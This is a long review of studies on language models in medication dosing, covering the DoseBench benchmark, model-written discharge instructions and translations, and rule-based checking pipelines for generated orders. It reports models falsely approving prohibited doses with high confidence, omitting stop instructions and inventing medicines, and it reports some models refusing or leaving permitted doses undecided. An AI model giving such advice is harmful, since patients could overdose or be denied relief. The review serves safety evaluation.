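The dose at 02:00 meets the interval rule but exceeds the daily limit. Anyone who counts by calendar day will miss this, because they will count it as the first dose of a new day. By 08:00, the previous day's 08:00 dose is exactly 24 hours old and no longer counts toward the limit.

A single extra dose would probably not hurt a healthy adult. The label's warning of severe liver damage applies above 4,000 mg in 24 hours, and the Arthritis Foundation's *Acetaminophen 500 mg* (2024) gives a general limit of 4,000 mg as well as the 3,000 mg limit for these pills. But at 4,000 mg, one dose of a cold remedy containing acetaminophen would push the total over the general limit.

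### DoseBench

Kousar, Han and colleagues created the DoseBench benchmark in *Can I Take Another Dose?* to test whether models can apply rules like these to everyday questions. It has 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen. Of these, 145 come from Reddit and most of the others come from existing medical datasets. Two annotators used US product labels to mark 74 of the proposed doses as allowed and 114 as prohibited. They marked the other 42 questions as ambiguous, usually because the person had left out something essential, such as the time of the last dose.

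Eight models answered each question five times, and the most common answer counted as final. A false approval means that a model told someone a prohibited dose is allowed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | False approvals | Ambiguous questions recognised | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.2 | 22.8 | 69.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57.8 | 24.6 | 16.7 | 90.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54.8 | 14.9 | 78.6 | 93.6 |
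| GPT-4o mini | 54.3 | 48.2 | 9.5 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.0 | 14.0 | 57.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6 | 36.0 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 85.1 |

These accuracy scores are poor, since answering "no" to everything would score 49.6%. They also don't show what kinds of mistakes each model made. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o mini approved 48.2% of the prohibited doses and Qwen only 14.0%. Qwen also allowed just 21.6% of the permitted doses, compared with 87.8% for GPT-4o mini. Someone with a headache who followed Qwen's advice would often get no relief, but a false approval could lead to an overdose.

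GPT-5.6 Terra approved 14.9% of prohibited doses and rejected 48.2%, leaving more than a third undecided. A low rate of false approvals therefore doesn't mean that a model correctly rejected the rest. Leaving a dose undecided is safer than approving it, but it doesn't help someone who needs a clear "no".

Consistency is the average share of a model's five answers to a question that matched its most common answer. It exceeded accuracy by 25 to 40 percentage points for every model, so repeating a question would often produce the same wrong answer. Stated confidence also did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's confidence averaged 92% when it was right and 86% when it was wrong.

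One person asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o mini approved this because the total did not exceed 4,000 mg a day, but it did not apply the usual single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. That limit was evidently available to the model, because it cited it when rejecting another person's plan to take 1,500 mg at once. It gave both answers with a confidence of 9 out of 10.

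Kousar and colleagues also tried a simple program with fixed dosing rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, mainly because it failed to extract the timing from ordinary sentences. It answered 34.2% of those 38 questions correctly.

### A checklist and a drug-facts sheet

The researchers then tried adding two kinds of help to the prompt. One was a checklist with reminders to check the strength, the proposed and earlier doses, the elapsed time, the rolling 24-hour total and any missing information. It contained no facts about the drugs. The other was a sheet with the label's dosing rules and warnings.

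With the checklist, all eight models made fewer false approvals (a median drop of 9.2 percentage points) and recognised more of the ambiguous questions (a median rise of 25 points). But accuracy fell for four models because they too often gave no definite answer. GPT-5.4 mini made no false approvals, but its accuracy halved to 30.9%, slightly below the 32.2% it would have scored by always answering "yes".

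The drug-facts sheet raised accuracy for all eight models, by a median of 3.7 points, but six of them recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions. False approvals rose for three models, fell for three and stayed the same for two. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 67.0%, the highest in the study, while its false approvals stayed at 14.9%. Perhaps having a rule to apply made the models more likely to assume details the question had left out.

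With both additions, false approvals fell for seven models and accuracy rose for seven, but five still recognised fewer ambiguous questions than they had with neither addition. GPT-5.6 Terra had 62.2% accuracy and 12.3% false approvals with both.

These results cover only two drugs and adult doses. Five of the eight models are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, released in 2024, and the three from OpenAI include two "mini" versions. Kousar and colleagues turned off reasoning for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra and asked every model for only a sentence or two of explanation. Adding up doses over 24 hours is easier when a model can write out the steps, so the scores may understate what the two newer models can do. Only 13 questions were mainly about the rolling total.

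The answer key is also stricter than some medical practice. Doctors may tell patients to take more than the label allows, and British packs of 500 mg paracetamol commonly allow 4,000 mg a day. Some "false approvals" would therefore be acceptable under a doctor's supervision or in another country, although 2,000 mg at once would also exceed the British single-dose limit.

### Writing a schedule instead of judging one

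In DoseBench, a person proposes a dose and the model judges it. A model that writes a regimen approves every dose in advance. If it orders "acetaminophen 1,000 mg every 6 hours", it has already allowed the dose at 02:00. For a fixed schedule, the daily total is easy to check:

1,000 mg × (24 ÷ 6) = 4,000 mg

To stay within the label, the model could change the interval to 8 hours, which reduces the daily total to 3,000 mg, or keep the 6-hour interval and add "no more than 3 doses in any 24 hours". The second option is better for pain that comes and goes, because the patient can take another dose sooner when the pain is bad.

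This sum assumes that the patient has taken no acetaminophen before the order starts and takes none outside it. A patient who took 1,000 mg at home at 16:00 should not have another 1,000 mg when a hospital order starts at 18:00, even if the order is appropriate for the following days. In DoseBench a model can answer that information is missing, but a model writing an order has to ask a question, leave a field blank or make an assumption. Most models recognised fewer ambiguous questions when they had the drug-facts sheet, so giving a model the label might also make it more likely to write an order without asking what the patient has already taken.

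Writing a schedule may be easier than judging one, because a model can often copy the standard directions for a product, whereas a DoseBench question may describe several doses at irregular times. The false-approval rates therefore don't show what share of model-written schedules would break a limit. The DoseBench questions closest to schedule writing are 32 about whether to continue or change a repeated schedule, but in those the patient supplies the schedule. To measure how well models write their own, researchers would have to check each schedule dose by dose, including the interval, the rolling total, the stop date and the patient's other medicines.

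## Errors in instructions written for patients

Most patients never see a doctor's signed order, only the package label or a page of hospital instructions that a person or a program has written from it. Even if the order is right, the patient may take the wrong number of tablets because the label is wrong, or keep taking an old medicine because the instructions leave out the line about stopping it.

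### From milligrams to tablets

*SigText*, a guide from Surescripts, which carries electronic prescriptions between US prescribers and pharmacies, puts the parts of a direction in a fixed order. The verb comes first, and additional information, such as a warning or the purpose of the medicine, comes last.

Kendall Hunt's *3.4 Interpretation of Prescriptions and Medication Orders*, from a pharmacy textbook, works through the order "10 mg po qhs prn insomnia". The abbreviations mean by mouth, every night at bedtime, and as needed. The pharmacy has 5 mg tablets, so the dose is:

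10 mg ÷ 5 mg per tablet = 2 tablets

The patient's version is "Take 2 tablets by mouth at bedtime as needed for insomnia". The original order contains no verb, so the writer has to choose one that fits the product, such as "take" for tablets, "apply" for creams or "inject" for insulin.

The direction "500 mg before procedure", the poor example from Pais and colleagues, needs the same division. The answer depends on the product:

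| Product | Amount that contains 500 mg |
|---|---|
| 500 mg tablets | 1 tablet |
| 250 mg tablets | 2 tablets |
| 200 mg tablets | 2½ tablets, which works only if the tablets can be split |
| Liquid with 250 mg in 5 mL | 10 mL |

Even "Take 2 tablets by mouth before procedure" doesn't specify how long before.

The directions for a taper depend even more on the product. Surescripts gives the example of a prednisone taper that starts at 60 mg a day with 10 mg tablets. The patient takes 6 tablets a day for two days, then 5 a day for two days, and so on "until gone". The full course lasts 12 days and uses 42 tablets. With 5 mg tablets and the same directions, every dose would be half the intended amount. If the pharmacy supplied only 30 of the 10 mg tablets, the patient would run out after six days, while still on 40 mg a day.

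Surescripts advises prescribers to write "as needed" only with a purpose, such as "for pain", and to state a duration only for treatments that end, such as a course of antibiotics. A patient whose cholesterol tablets are labelled "for 30 days" may think the treatment stops after a month. A label standard reproduced by the U.S. Access Board recommends numerals and specific times of day, so a label should list a morning dose and an evening dose separately instead of using the phrase "twice daily". Surescripts would probably accept "twice daily".

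People often write poor directions too. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions*, checked 25,000 prescriptions that US pharmacies received on one day in July 2014. The directions in 10.1% of them were likely to confuse pharmacy staff or force them to call the prescriber. The most common problem was a missing dose. In 168 prescriptions, the directions conflicted with the product, such as "5 mL" for a metronidazole tablet. Pharmacists presumably fixed many of these problems before any patient saw them, so the 10.1% figure can't be compared directly with error rates in text that a model writes for patients.

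Yang and colleagues found 832 ways of writing "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily". Pais and colleagues describe MEDIC, an Amazon Pharmacy system that picks out the core parts of a direction and assembles them into a complete one.

### How the meaning changes

When a model rewrites an order for a patient, the result can differ from the original in several ways.

| Failure | Original | What the patient reads | Possible result |
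|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 500 mg, from 250 mg tablets | "Take 1 tablet" | Half the dose |
| Missing change | Start metoprolol and stop atenolol | "Start metoprolol" | The patient takes two drugs that both slow the heart |
| Invented step | Swallow the extended-release tablet | "Crush the tablet if it is hard to swallow" | Too much drug at once |
| Lost condition | 1 tablet as needed for pain, no more than 3 in 24 hours | "Take 1 tablet when you have pain" | The patient goes over the daily limit |
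| Mistranslation | Take 1 tablet once daily | A Spanish label that keeps the English word "once" | The patient may take 11 tablets, because "once" is Spanish for eleven |
| Conflict with the order | 250 mg tablets | "Take 5 mL" | The patient can't follow the directions or has to guess |

A pharmacist could catch any of these errors by comparing the instructions with the order, but the patient usually has only the instructions. "Take 1 tablet" looks as sensible as "Take 2 tablets", and a missing line leaves no gap. Someone who has taken a medicine for years may notice that the number of tablets has changed, but could reasonably assume the doctor changed it on purpose. A patient starting a new medicine has no earlier instructions to compare. The conflict in the last row is the easiest to notice because tablets aren't measured in millilitres.

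Patients leaving hospital are also often tired and anxious. According to a 2026 commentary, *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center*, only 47% of emergency patients correctly recalled spoken discharge advice, and 58% correctly recalled written advice. Patients who struggle to remember correct advice are unlikely to notice when instructions leave something out.

### Missing and invented medicines in discharge instructions

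Omissions are especially dangerous after a hospital stay, because the patient probably still has the old medicines at home. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Mistral NeMo, an open model from 2024, to write discharge instructions. They trained both on 28,673 hospital summaries from MIMIC-IV and the accompanying instructions. One version got a basic 21-word prompt, and the other a 587-word prompt that listed what to include, such as medication changes with clear doses.

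In one case, doctors had lowered the patient's dose of amlodipine, stopped hydrochlorothiazide and replaced atenolol with metoprolol. The patient also had to take warfarin, and inject Lovenox (a brand of enoxaparin) until the warfarin reached an effective level. The basic version left out all of these changes.

The detailed version mentioned metoprolol, warfarin and Lovenox but left out the instruction to stop atenolol. A patient who took both atenolol and metoprolol could develop a dangerously slow heartbeat or low blood pressure. Alqahtani and colleagues credit this version with including the blood thinners, but the passage they quote only tells the patient to "continue" both, without saying when to stop the Lovenox. Someone who kept injecting it after the warfarin had taken full effect would have a higher risk of serious bleeding.

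Another patient had come in with vertigo. The basic version described someone with speech problems, hallucinations and heart disease. The detailed version got the vertigo right but added that the patient had started Valium and should take it as needed for dizziness. The doctor's instructions did not mention Valium, so the researchers counted it as invented. But the model had also received the rest of the hospital summary, which may have mentioned the drug. If so, the model did not invent it, but may have turned a hospital treatment into one to continue at home.

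Two consultants rated the safety of both versions' instructions for 40 patients:

| Rating | Basic version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 16 |
| Safe after minor changes | 3 | 22 |
| Not safe | 34 | 2 |

Only one doctor rated each case, so there is no way to tell how often a second doctor would have agreed. The researchers picked the examples above for their safety problems and did not count how often each kind of error occurred.

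An automatic measure of similarity to the doctors' own instructions hardly reflected this difference in safety, since leaving out a single line about atenolol changes little of the text. The basic version scored 78.9% and the detailed one 87.1%, although doctors rated 85% of the basic version's instructions unsafe and only 5% of the detailed version's.

The basic version may have been an unusually weak comparison. Even after training on thousands of doctors' instructions, it used a type of heading that never appeared in them, which suggests that the training did not work well. The study is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much a longer prompt helps.

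### Ratings by prescribers in Brazil

A test in Brazil started from prescriptions instead of hospital summaries. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026), 62 doctors, nurses and dentists read invented cases and each prescribed one medicine per case in a copy of the national health record system. A model then wrote instructions for the patient, and the prescriber rated them without knowing which model had written them.

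The three systems were ChatGPT-4.0, the much smaller open model Llama 3.1-8B, and the same Llama model with retrieval from official patient leaflets. Each received 66 ratings.

| Result | ChatGPT-4.0 | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama with leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score out of 100 | 88.4 | 66.5 | 79.9 |
| Could lead to incorrect use | 15 (22.7%) | 19 (28.8%) | 19 (28.8%) |
| Contradictory or vague | 4 (6.1%) | 23 (34.8%) | 11 (16.7%) |
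| Factual error that was not medical | 1 (1.5%) | 10 (15.2%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Unrelated or meaningless information | 7 (10.6%) | 9 (13.6%) | 6 (9.1%) |

The numbers are least reliable for the most serious category. Reis and colleagues print 22.8% for both Llama versions, although 19 out of 66 is 28.8%. They also give the two versions different confidence intervals, though the intervals should match if the counts are the same. The interval for Llama with leaflets is consistent with 16 errors out of 66, or 24.2%.

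Prescribers thought that more than a fifth of each system's instructions could lead a patient to use the medicine incorrectly. ChatGPT's instructions were much less vague than those from Llama alone, and their median score was 22 points higher, but they did not have clearly fewer of these potentially harmful errors. With only 66 ratings per system, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

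The leaflets roughly halved the number of vague instructions and factual errors, but they did not make the language simpler. Llama scored 5.4 out of 8 for simple language both with and without them, compared with 7.1 for ChatGPT. Official leaflets contain a lot of technical detail, and some of it may have ended up in the instructions.

Unsafe instructions can still get a high overall score, because correctness makes up 16 of the 56 weighted points and the rest are for clarity, usefulness, completeness and simple language. Instructions with no points for correctness and full marks for everything else would score 71 out of 100, more than Llama's median. Few prescribers would call such instructions useful, but high marks for writing can still partly offset a medical error in the total.

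Prescribers also disagreed widely about some cases. For one case, the scores for Llama with leaflets had a standard deviation equal to 86% of their mean. Some of the errors may therefore be one person's opinion. The error counts also don't measure how much harm the errors would have caused, since an instruction to take a tablet at a slightly inconvenient time could fall into the same category as a double dose.

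Because each case involved only one medicine, the test could not reveal missing stop instructions or duplicated drugs. No patients took part, so the clarity ratings show only what prescribers expected patients to understand. Both models are old as of late 2026.

### Translated instructions

Translated instructions are also hard to check, because often neither the doctor nor the patient can read both versions. If the doctor doesn't know Somali and the patient reads only Somali, neither can compare the translation with the English.

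Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, tested real instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. They used Azure AI Translator, which is software made specifically for translation and not a large language model. The hospital's informatics leaders had preferred it because they worried that a language model might invent content. Professional translators, who did not know which versions came from the software, graded 148 sections in each language. These are the shares of sections with an error that could delay, impair or harm care:

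| Language | Software | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The most serious translation errors left out something the patient had to do. One set of instructions described a "yellow zone", in which the patient feels unwell and needs to take rescue medicines as well as the usual ones. The translation kept "I do not feel good" but left out the medicines. In another error, a direction to check the position of a feeding tube became one to check a "test tube".

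For *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), Wu, Mackey and colleagues used ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in September 2024 to translate four short sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Hospital translators found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT's translations and a total of five in those from Copilot and Google Translate. Most of these errors seem to have involved abbreviations and explanations of the diagnosis, not medicines. ChatGPT's result is encouraging, but 12 short translations are too few to show that harmful errors are rare.

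Results for other languages vary too. A 2026 review, *Beyond translation*, describes a study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated more than 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, accuracy was about 89% for ChatGPT and 80% for Google, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but made more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole.

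The Chinese results look much better in Kong's study than in the Seattle study, but the two studies used different tools and grading methods. Martos and colleagues also argue that the instructions doctors give out are harder to translate than the standard texts many studies use. A sentence-level score can make a long document look safer than it is. In Seattle, the software made a potentially harmful error in 7% of the Spanish sections but in 24% of the complete sets of Spanish instructions. Professional translators made such an error in 12% of the complete sets, and the difference between their rate and the software's could be due to chance.

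US rules require a qualified person to review a machine translation when accuracy is essential, which seems to cover most medication directions. Sometimes the pharmacist, rather than the patient, can't read the text. In the prescriptions that Yang and colleagues checked, a clear Spanish direction to take one tablet twice a day was categorized as "non-English/uninterpretable" text.

### Whether patients understand and follow the instructions

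There is also good evidence that language models can make medical letters easier to understand. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, tested 48 trained patient actors in Germany between May and September 2024. Each actor read, in random order, an ordinary discharge letter and a version GPT-4 had rewritten for patients, and answered questions about them in their own words.

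The actors fully reported 66.9% of the points about medicines after reading GPT-4's letter, compared with 50.8% after the ordinary one. The ordinary letter listed medicines in a condensed table, while GPT-4's explained in plain sentences what had changed and what each medicine was for, such as controlling blood sugar.

GPT-4 had also left out five of the 72 points that doctors considered important. Holderried and colleagues excluded those five from the main comparison, which favoured the generated letters, but they report that including them did not change the overall pattern. After reading GPT-4's letter, the actors still failed to mention 24.3% of the remaining points. They did worst on preventing complications, such as recognising and responding to signs of low blood sugar. Patients who are ill or frightened might understand less of either letter.

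Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, found a larger effect in Italy, using GPT-4 in 2023. Among 341 adults, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 for GPT-4's letter and 2 for the original. For people with no health care background, the medians were 3.5 and 1. Among 791 medical and nursing students, they were 4 and 3 on a six-point version of the test.

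A standard readability formula gave the original and rewritten letters almost the same score, so shorter words and sentences don't explain the improvement. Better organisation and added explanations probably helped more. GPT-4's letter did not help people find the date of their follow-up appointment. The hospital letters were invented. About a quarter of the adults dropped out before finishing the comprehension questions, although the numbers were similar in both groups.

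In *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language* (2025), readers reported that they understood the converted letters better and felt less need to ask a health professional to explain them.

These benefits depend on the instructions being correct. "Take 2 tablets in the morning" is easier to follow than an abbreviation, but if the correct amount is one tablet, the clear version may be more likely to cause an overdose, whereas a confusing label might prompt the patient to call the pharmacy. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* (2026) reports that up to 18% of the discharge materials written by earlier models contained potentially harmful inaccuracies, and that newer models have reduced the risk.

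None of these studies checked whether patients took their medicines correctly at home. Reis and colleagues cite their earlier review, in which AI tools improved adherence (how well patients stick to their treatment) by 6.7% to 32.7% in randomised trials. That range covers AI tools for adherence in general, so the improvement can't be attributed to instructions written by language models. Reis and colleagues also note that simpler wording has a significant effect on adherence only when health educators counsel patients repeatedly.

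## Automated checks on a generated order

Ordinary software can catch some wrong doses, impossible products and contradictory directions before an order reaches a pharmacist or a patient. A checking pipeline runs several small programs in turn, each of which tests for particular faults. A full pipeline would:

1. put the order into fixed fields
2. match the drug and strength to a product database
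3. calculate the dose
4. apply dose-range and frequency rules
5. check the order against the patient's record
6. compare the directions with the order
7. stop if anything is missing

Most of these checks follow rules that people wrote, so the same order always gets the same result. But a rule catches only mistakes that someone anticipated, and only if the software has the data to apply it.

### Putting the order into fields

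An automated check on the daily dose needs the amount, unit and interval in separate fields. Either the language model fills in these fields itself, or it writes ordinary text and another program extracts them.

Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025), in *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français*, tested the extraction of dosing instructions from scanned French prescriptions. One of their examples is "1 ampoule tous les 2 mois pendant 4 mois", or one ampoule every two months for four months. Apart from the duration, it becomes:

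| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Amount | 1 |
| Unit | ampoule |
| Doses per period | 1 |
| Length of period | 2 |
| Unit of period | month |

If a program swapped the 1 and the 2 in the timing fields, the patient would get two ampoules a month instead of one every two months, four times the intended amount. Bobkova and colleagues therefore counted an answer as correct only if every field was right.

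With simple prompts, seven language models scored between 6% (Llama 3.2) and 51% (Gemma 2). An older system at Posos, the French company where most of the researchers worked, did much better. It uses a small trained model to find the doses and times in a sentence, and hand-written rules to combine them. From "3 cp le matin" (three tablets in the morning), the rules derive a frequency of once a day. Language models matched this system only after extra training on examples the older system had labelled. This saved a lot of manual labelling, but the models could also have learned some of the older system's mistakes.

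The best result, 91%, came from using the older system first and switching to a language model when a confidence score fell below 0.8. About one instruction in 11 still had at least one error. The language models were old and several were small, so current ones may do much better.

An extraction error can undermine every later check. If the program reads "every 8 hours" as "every 12 hours", the dose rules will test the misread version of the order and may pass it.

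A model that fills in the fields itself avoids this conversion, but it may not follow the required format. In *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, Karim and Uzuner (2025) had Llama 4 Scout extract medical orders from doctor-patient conversations. They first asked for strict JSON, a common format for labelled fields, but the model often added extra fields or comments. It followed a simpler comma-separated format more consistently. Their program then marked missing fields as empty and discarded any answer it couldn't repair.

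Discarding an answer does little harm in a benchmark, but in a hospital the discarded line might be the patient's only antibiotic. The software must therefore alert someone when it drops an order.

Many current model services can enforce a format by giving a probability of zero to any token that would break it. This guarantees that the dose field contains a number, but not that the number is right. It can also cause errors, because a model with no basis for choosing a duration must still write one if the form requires it. If the form accepts "unknown", a later check can stop the order and request the missing duration.

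### Matching the order to a real product

The next program looks up the drug, strength and form in a list of products, such as RxNorm from the US National Library of Medicine. RxNorm's weekly and monthly updates can lag behind new approvals. Pais and colleagues therefore combined it with the FDA's daily product data and the pharmacy's catalogue for MEDIC, the Amazon Pharmacy system that rewrites directions. The combined list covered about 99% of the pharmacy's medicines. A lookup can't distinguish the other 1% from invented products.

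This step is well suited to catching invented products like those that Henry and colleagues found in GPT-4o's lists. It would also show that GPT-4o's bupropion order left out the release type. The diltiazem order is harder to resolve because it matches both an immediate-release and a 12-hour product. The software should then ask which product is intended instead of taking the first match.

A drug database lookup won't catch a real product that is wrong for the patient. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety, and both come as 25 mg tablets. If a model confuses the two names, the order will still pass the lookup because the product exists.

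### Calculators and retrieval

When a model uses a calculator, it chooses a formula and supplies the numbers, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. The leading models tested by Levin and colleagues already got simple dose calculations right in 2024, so a calculator may now be most useful for recording which weight and rule were used to calculate the dose.

A calculator can still return the wrong dose if the model enters the wrong numbers. Suppose a child weighs 44 pounds, which is 20 kg, and the model enters 44 as the weight in kilograms. At 15 mg/kg, the calculator returns 660 mg instead of 300 mg. The program would be safer if it took the weight, its unit and the measurement date directly from the patient's record. A person or program also has to request the right calculation. In the enoxaparin example, the software detects the woman's weak kidneys only if it runs the formula.

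Retrieval can supply a missing dosing rule, but in *Don't stop the heart*, GPT-5-chat still got about a third of its answers wrong when it had the rules. The researchers also criticise an earlier benchmark, MedAgentBench, for testing potassium dosing with a single rule, which they consider too simple for real patients. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, a drug-facts sheet raised accuracy but made most models worse at noticing missing information. OpenEvidence, which searches medical sources, still gave the dangerously high dose that the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy reported.

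Some of these failures happen because the model has to read a passage and then apply it. A stricter design stores the rule as fields and lets a program apply it. For a child's paracetamol, the program would take the smaller of two numbers:

dose = min(15 mg/kg × weight, 1,000 mg)

The program always applies the 1,000 mg maximum, which a model might omit. But if the model looks up the wrong rule, such as the one for a different illness, the program will apply that rule just as exactly.

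### Dose-range and frequency rules

A dose-range check can test one dose, the daily total and, with a frequency rule, the gap between doses:

minimum dose ≤ dose ≤ maximum dose

dose × doses per day ≤ daily maximum

hours between doses ≥ minimum gap

For weekly methotrexate, a minimum gap of 168 hours, or seven days, exposes a daily order even when each dose is within the limits.

Software can compare amounts only if it can convert their units. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Dosing Order Check User Manual* (2014) describes a system for the department's pharmacies. Its revision history shows that "PUMP(S)" was added to the list of dose units in June 2018. Some gels come in pump bottles, and software can't check "2 pumps" against a limit in milligrams unless it knows how much drug one pump releases. If it can't convert the unit, it should report that it has not checked the dose, because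 a pharmacist may take the lack of a warning to mean that the dose is safe.

The limits also have to suit the patient's size. CLOSLER's *Lessons from the headlines* describes the 2024 death of two-year-old De'Markus Page, who received an overdose of potassium phosphate after a hospital missed a decimal point. Ten times the right dose for a toddler can be an ordinary dose for an adult, so a single limit for all ages would not reliably catch this mistake.

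An automated check can pass a dose that is normal for the drug but wrong for the patient. Its limits have to allow the right dose for everyone the check covers, so a dose that is right for one of those people will pass for all of them.

Gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, has an especially wide dose range. The US label gives 900 to 3,600 mg a day for adults with healthy kidneys, but only 100 to 300 mg a day when creatinine clearance is about 15 mL/min. A rule that covers both groups has to accept anything from 100 to 3,600 mg a day. An order for 600 mg three times a day falls in the middle of that range, but for a patient with failing kidneys it is six times the label's maximum for that group. The drug builds up and can cause confusion, extreme drowsiness and slow breathing.

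Automated checks can miss even a tenfold dosing error. Prednisone doses commonly run from 5 to 60 mg a day, depending on the illness, so a program that checks the dose using only the drug's name will accept 50 mg for a patient who needs 5 mg.

Pharmacists can narrow the range of doses an automated check accepts by writing separate limits for each age group, illness and level of kidney function. Each added distinction catches more errors but requires another fact about the patient.

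### The patient's record

Software with access to the patient's record can check for allergies, interactions, pregnancy, duplicated ingredients and lab results that call for a different dose. It can't account for facts nobody entered, such as ibuprofen the patient bought in a supermarket. Its checks can also be wrong when the data is old, such as a creatinine result from last month.

Missing data can cause a less obvious failure. For example, a rule may show an alert if clearance is below 30. Many databases and programming languages don't treat an empty value as below 30, so no alert appears when the clearance field is empty. The order then looks as though it passed the kidney check, although the software never made the comparison.

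The search for missing information should cover the data each rule needs as well as the fields of the order. It works better before each check than once at the end. For example, if a weight-based order lacks the patient's weight, the pipeline should stop before the calculator runs.

Most of these rules also check only the medicines in the order. If the model omits an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, there is no dose to test. This gap is serious because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in general medical advice were omissions. Pharmacists can write rules for some common pairs, such as a laxative with a long-term opioid, but they would have to anticipate each one.

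### Comparing the directions with the order

A program can check the patient's directions by turning them back into fields and recalculating the dose. For example, "Take 2 capsules", with 250 mg in each capsule, should match a 500 mg dose. The program can compare the route, frequency and duration in the same way.

Comparing an order with its written directions catches mistakes that the model made while writing the directions. If the order itself is wrong but the directions describe it accurately, the two will match and the check will pass. Comparing the order with a second source, such as the doctor's original note or the patient's previous prescription, can help catch these errors. For example, a mistaken daily methotrexate order matches a label that reads "daily", but not last month's order for a weekly dose.

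### Four wrong orders in the pipeline

The table shows the result of every check on four invented orders, even when an earlier check has already stopped the order. The results assume US products, one general dose range for each drug and a complete record for each patient.

- **Amlodipine:** 50 mg once a day, as five 10 mg tablets, for a patient who needs 5 mg
- **Apixaban:** one 10 mg tablet twice a day for seven days
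- **Methotrexate:** 15 mg every day, as six 2.5 mg tablets, for arthritis
- **Gabapentin:** one 600 mg tablet three times a day for a patient with a clearance of 15 mL/min

| Check | Amlodipine (tenfold dose) | Apixaban (nonexistent strength) | Methotrexate (weekly drug daily) | Gabapentin (kidney failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Product database | Pass | **Stop:** no 10 mg tablet | Pass | Pass |
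| Calculator | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dose range | **Stop:** above 10 mg a day | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Frequency rule | Pass | Pass | **Stop:** less than 7 days apart | Pass |
| Patient's record | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Stop:** too much for these kidneys |
| Directions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Missing information | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Each order fails only one check, so it could get through if that check lacks the necessary rule or lab result. A daily dose limit for methotrexate, or a comparison with the patient's earlier methotrexate prescriptions, would provide a second chance to catch the methotrexate order.

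The apixaban dose is correct, because many patients with a new clot take 10 mg twice a day for the first week. But US pharmacies stock 5 mg tablets. If someone substituted 5 mg tablets and left "take one tablet" on the label, the patient would get half the dose when the risk from the clot is high.

### Hard stops and soft warnings

When an order fails a check, the software can respond with a hard stop or a soft warning. A hard stop blocks the order until someone changes it or gives a specific justification. A soft warning lets the prescriber continue, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list.

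Hard stops suit orders that can't be right, such as one with no unit or one for a tablet that doesn't exist. For other orders, whether to use a hard stop depends on how often the rule has legitimate exceptions. Some cancer treatments use methotrexate daily for a few days, so a complete ban on daily use would block correct orders. ISMP recommends a hard stop on daily oral methotrexate that the prescriber can clear only by confirming a suitable cancer diagnosis.

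Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 1,000 orders contain a dangerous dose. A check flags nine of them, but also flags 5% of the 990 correct orders, or about 50. Only about 15% of the 59 alerts are then real. Making every alert a hard stop would delay roughly 50 correct treatments. Soft warnings would delay fewer, but prescribers who see mostly false alarms may begin to dismiss the real ones.

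An alert also needs to identify the right problem. If the software reports a drug interaction when the real error is a tenfold overdose, the prescriber may replace the other drug and leave the overdose in place. *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* introduced PsiBench in June 2026 to test language models against the standards for certifying hospital ordering systems. A separate tier of the benchmark tests whether alerts fall into the right category.

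With a generated order, software can also send the alert back to the model for revision. This is convenient for a missing unit or a badly formatted line, but it may hide the cause of a wrong dose. After an alert that 50 mg of amlodipine exceeds the limit, the model could write 10 mg, which passes but is still twice what the patient needs. After an alert that there is no 10 mg apixaban tablet, it could change the strength without adjusting the number of tablets. The pipeline should therefore repeat every check after any change and keep the rejected version so that a pharmacist can see what happened.

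### MEDIC at Amazon Pharmacy

MEDIC is one of the few systems of this kind with published results from live use. It helps technicians retype prescribers' directions for patients. It takes the direction and the identity of the drug as inputs and works in three stages.

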